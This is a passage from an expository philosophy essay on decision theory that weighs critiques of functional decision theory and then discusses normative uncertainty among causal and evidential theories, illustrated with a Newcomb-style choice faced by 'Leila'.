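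This is a good answer to the example of the demon, but causal theorists already agree that it pays to be a one-boxer. If Leila could bind herself before the prediction to take one box, they would say she should, since that would cause the predictor to fill the box. They deny that she should take one box when it is too late to affect the prediction. To move from "this is the best disposition to have" to "this is the best act", functional theorists need the further premise that an act is rational if it comes from the best disposition. Thorstad rejected a similar inference when he judged the traveller's hotel booking separately from her procedure for choosing it.

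The philosopher William MacAskill develops this point in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He says it is unclear whether Yudkowsky and Soares mean to assess acts, agents, procedures or the outputs of procedures. The answer, he says, determines which theory "gets the most utility". In his main example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would take the right one. If she had predicted that the agent would take the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. She made only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions.

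Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box, even though the agent can see the bomb in it. This makes sense if we judge dispositions. People disposed to take the left box almost never find a bomb there and save $100 each, so their disposition is better on average unless death is at least as bad as losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. But the agent in the example has already found the bomb, and she can save her life for $100. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must recommend the act with the best outcome when the agent knows for certain what each act will lead to. Causal and evidential decision theory both do so here.

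The example shows that the best disposition can lead to a terrible act, so a critic who calls the agent's choice suboptimal has to say whether she means the act or the disposition. It doesn't show that judging dispositions is a mistake, because a designer who had to choose an agent's disposition before the prediction could reasonably choose the one that takes the left box.

Functional decision theory's verdicts are also sometimes unclear. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English to take both, and that the predictor looks only at nationality. The predictor then has no model of Leila's procedure, so the theory seems to recommend taking both boxes, even if the accuracy and the prizes are the same as before. Applying the theory also requires deciding whether two physical systems run the same procedure. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign whenever ours doesn't.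 If the sign means "positive" in that country, the two calculators do the same sums, but if it means "negative", they don't. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines themselves settles which meaning is right.

A functional theorist who will take one box has to evaluate taking both by imagining that her procedure produces an output it can't produce, which is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. In his review of the theory, Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under such an assumption, which they acknowledge is an open problem. He asks why they don't have the agent suppose instead that she is the kind of person who takes both boxes, which at least could be true.

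### Weighing the theories

Leila may have followed all these arguments and still not know which theory is right. Philosophers call this *normative uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty about the correct standard of choice rather than about the facts. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, proposes that decision theory should take this uncertainty into account. An agent can do so by weighting the stakes under each theory by her confidence in that theory.

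Suppose Leila is 90% confident in the causal theory and 10% confident in the evidential theory. By the causal theory, taking both boxes is better by $1,000, which weighted by her confidence is 0.9 × $1,000 = $900. By the evidential theory, taking one box is better by $979,000, which weighted the same way is 0.1 × $979,000 = $97,900. She should therefore take one box, although she is fairly sure that taking both is right. Taking both becomes the better choice only when her confidence in the evidential theory falls below about 0.1%.

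MacAskill uses the idea to explain why people's intuitions seem to agree with the causal theory in some cases but not in others. In the lesion case, many people think it is rational to smoke, as the causal theory implies. In another case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he is nearly sure that only a psychopath would press it, and he doesn't want to die. According to the causal theory, he should press it if he starts out confident that he isn't a psychopath, but most people think he shouldn't.

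A person who is 80% confident in the causal theory and 20% confident in the evidential theory can agree with both intuitions if the stakes differ. If smoking is better by 10 points under the causal theory and abstaining is better by 5 under the evidential theory, then weighting by confidence gives 8 points for smoking and 1 for abstaining. If pressing the button is better by 10 under the causal theory and not pressing is better by 500 under the evidential theory, the same weighting gives 8 points for pressing and 100 for not pressing. MacAskill also argues that accounting for this uncertainty gives us new reasons to prefer the causal theory.

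*The Evidentialist's Wager*, a later paper by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, considers an altruist who is much more confident in the causal theory than in the evidential theory. If many other people reason as she does, her choice is evidence about what all of them will do, so the stakes are far higher under the evidential theory than under the causal theory. The paper concludes that she should follow the evidential theory, which she can do while still believing that the causal theory is correct.

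All these calculations assume that a point under one theory is worth as much as a point under another. For Leila the assumption is fairly natural, because both theories value each outcome at the same number of dollars. But they differ on how much reason she has to choose one act over another, and she can't compare those reasons from the dollar figures alone. She would still take one box unless a dollar under the evidential theory counted for less than about 1/109 of a dollar under the causal theory. If she instead scaled the theories so that each had equal stakes in this choice, her 90% confidence in the causal theory would lead her to take both boxes.

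The comparison is harder for moral theories that don't share a measure of value. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) has one chapter on comparing stakes across theories and another partly on "fanaticism", the worry that a theory can determine an agent's choices because its stakes are enormous, even if she has almost no confidence in it.

Leila could avoid comparing stakes by following whichever theory she finds most credible. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, call this rule My Favourite Theory and argue against it. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, shows that it can recommend a series of choices that every theory the agent takes seriously ranks below the opposite choices. For example, suppose that on Monday Leila slightly favours the first of two theories, and chooses an option that it scores 1 point above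 the alternative and the second scores 10 points below. On Tuesday a new argument makes her favour the second theory, and she chooses an option that it scores 1 point above the alternative and the first scores 10 points below. Each theory scores her two choices together 9 points below the alternatives. Gustafsson argues that other rules that avoid comparing stakes have the same problem.

### Which rule governs uncertainty about rules?

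Leila takes one box if she weighs the theories, and both if she follows her favourite theory. If she doesn't know which of these rules is right, she seems to need a third rule to choose between them, then a fourth, and so on. An agent who accounts for the time and effort of deliberating faces a similar regress, but Leila would face this one even if thinking took no time or effort.

The economist Philip Trammell has shown that, under certain conditions, the answers converge as the agent goes up the levels. Suppose, for example, that one rule ranks one-boxing 100 points above two-boxing and another ranks it 20 points below. Leila is considering two methods for combining these figures. The first takes the average, which is 40, and the second gives the lower figure three times as much weight, which makes 10. She is equally unsure how to combine 40 and 10, but applying the same two methods to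 them gives 25 and 17.5, and applying them again gives about 21.3 and 19.4. The figures approach 20 points in favor of one-boxing, so Leila should take one box, even though she never settles on a method.

Convergence depends on which methods she takes seriously. If one method always gave the higher figure and the other the lower, the answers would stay at 100 and −20 for ever. An agent who takes My Favourite Theory seriously might have no figures to combine, since that rule selects an option without scoring it. Trammell's solution therefore helps people who already agree that such scores make sense.

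The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks that the regress can stop only at a standard that applies to people whether or not they believe it. He gives this status to a single principle, which requires people to act in line with their own beliefs about what they ought to do. On his view, Leila's doubts about decision theory can affect what it is rational for her to do, but doubts about this principle can't.

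Brian Weatherson goes further in *Normative Externalism* (2019), arguing that the correct standards apply to people regardless of what they believe about them. Someone with sincere but cruel principles doesn't act well by living up to them. On this view, Leila's 90% confidence in the causal theory has no bearing on whether she should take both boxes, and she needs no further rule to deal with her uncertainty.

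Critics of this view can appeal to the case of Dr Jill. We didn't call her prescription a poor choice just because she couldn't tell which state John was in, so it may seem unfair to judge Leila by a theory she has good reason to doubt. Weatherson denies that ignorance of the facts and ignorance of the right standard excuse people in the same way. His position avoids the regress, but telling someone who is unsure of the standard to follow the correct one gives her little help in deciding what to do.

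Suppose Leila takes both boxes. If the causal theory is correct, Weatherson's view implies that she made the best choice, even if she had been 90% confident in the evidential theory. If the evidential theory is correct, she fell short by $979,000, however good her reasons for doubting it. If she ought to weigh the theories by her confidence in them, her choice was suboptimal by 97,000 weighted points, whichever theory is correct. On Tarsney's view, what matters is whether she went against her own beliefs about what she ought to do.

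Suppose that she hedges and takes one box, and that the causal theory is correct. She has then given up $1,000 that she could have had by taking both boxes. An externalist can call the choice suboptimal without blaming her, since she was protecting herself against being wrong about a question that has divided decision theorists since 1969.
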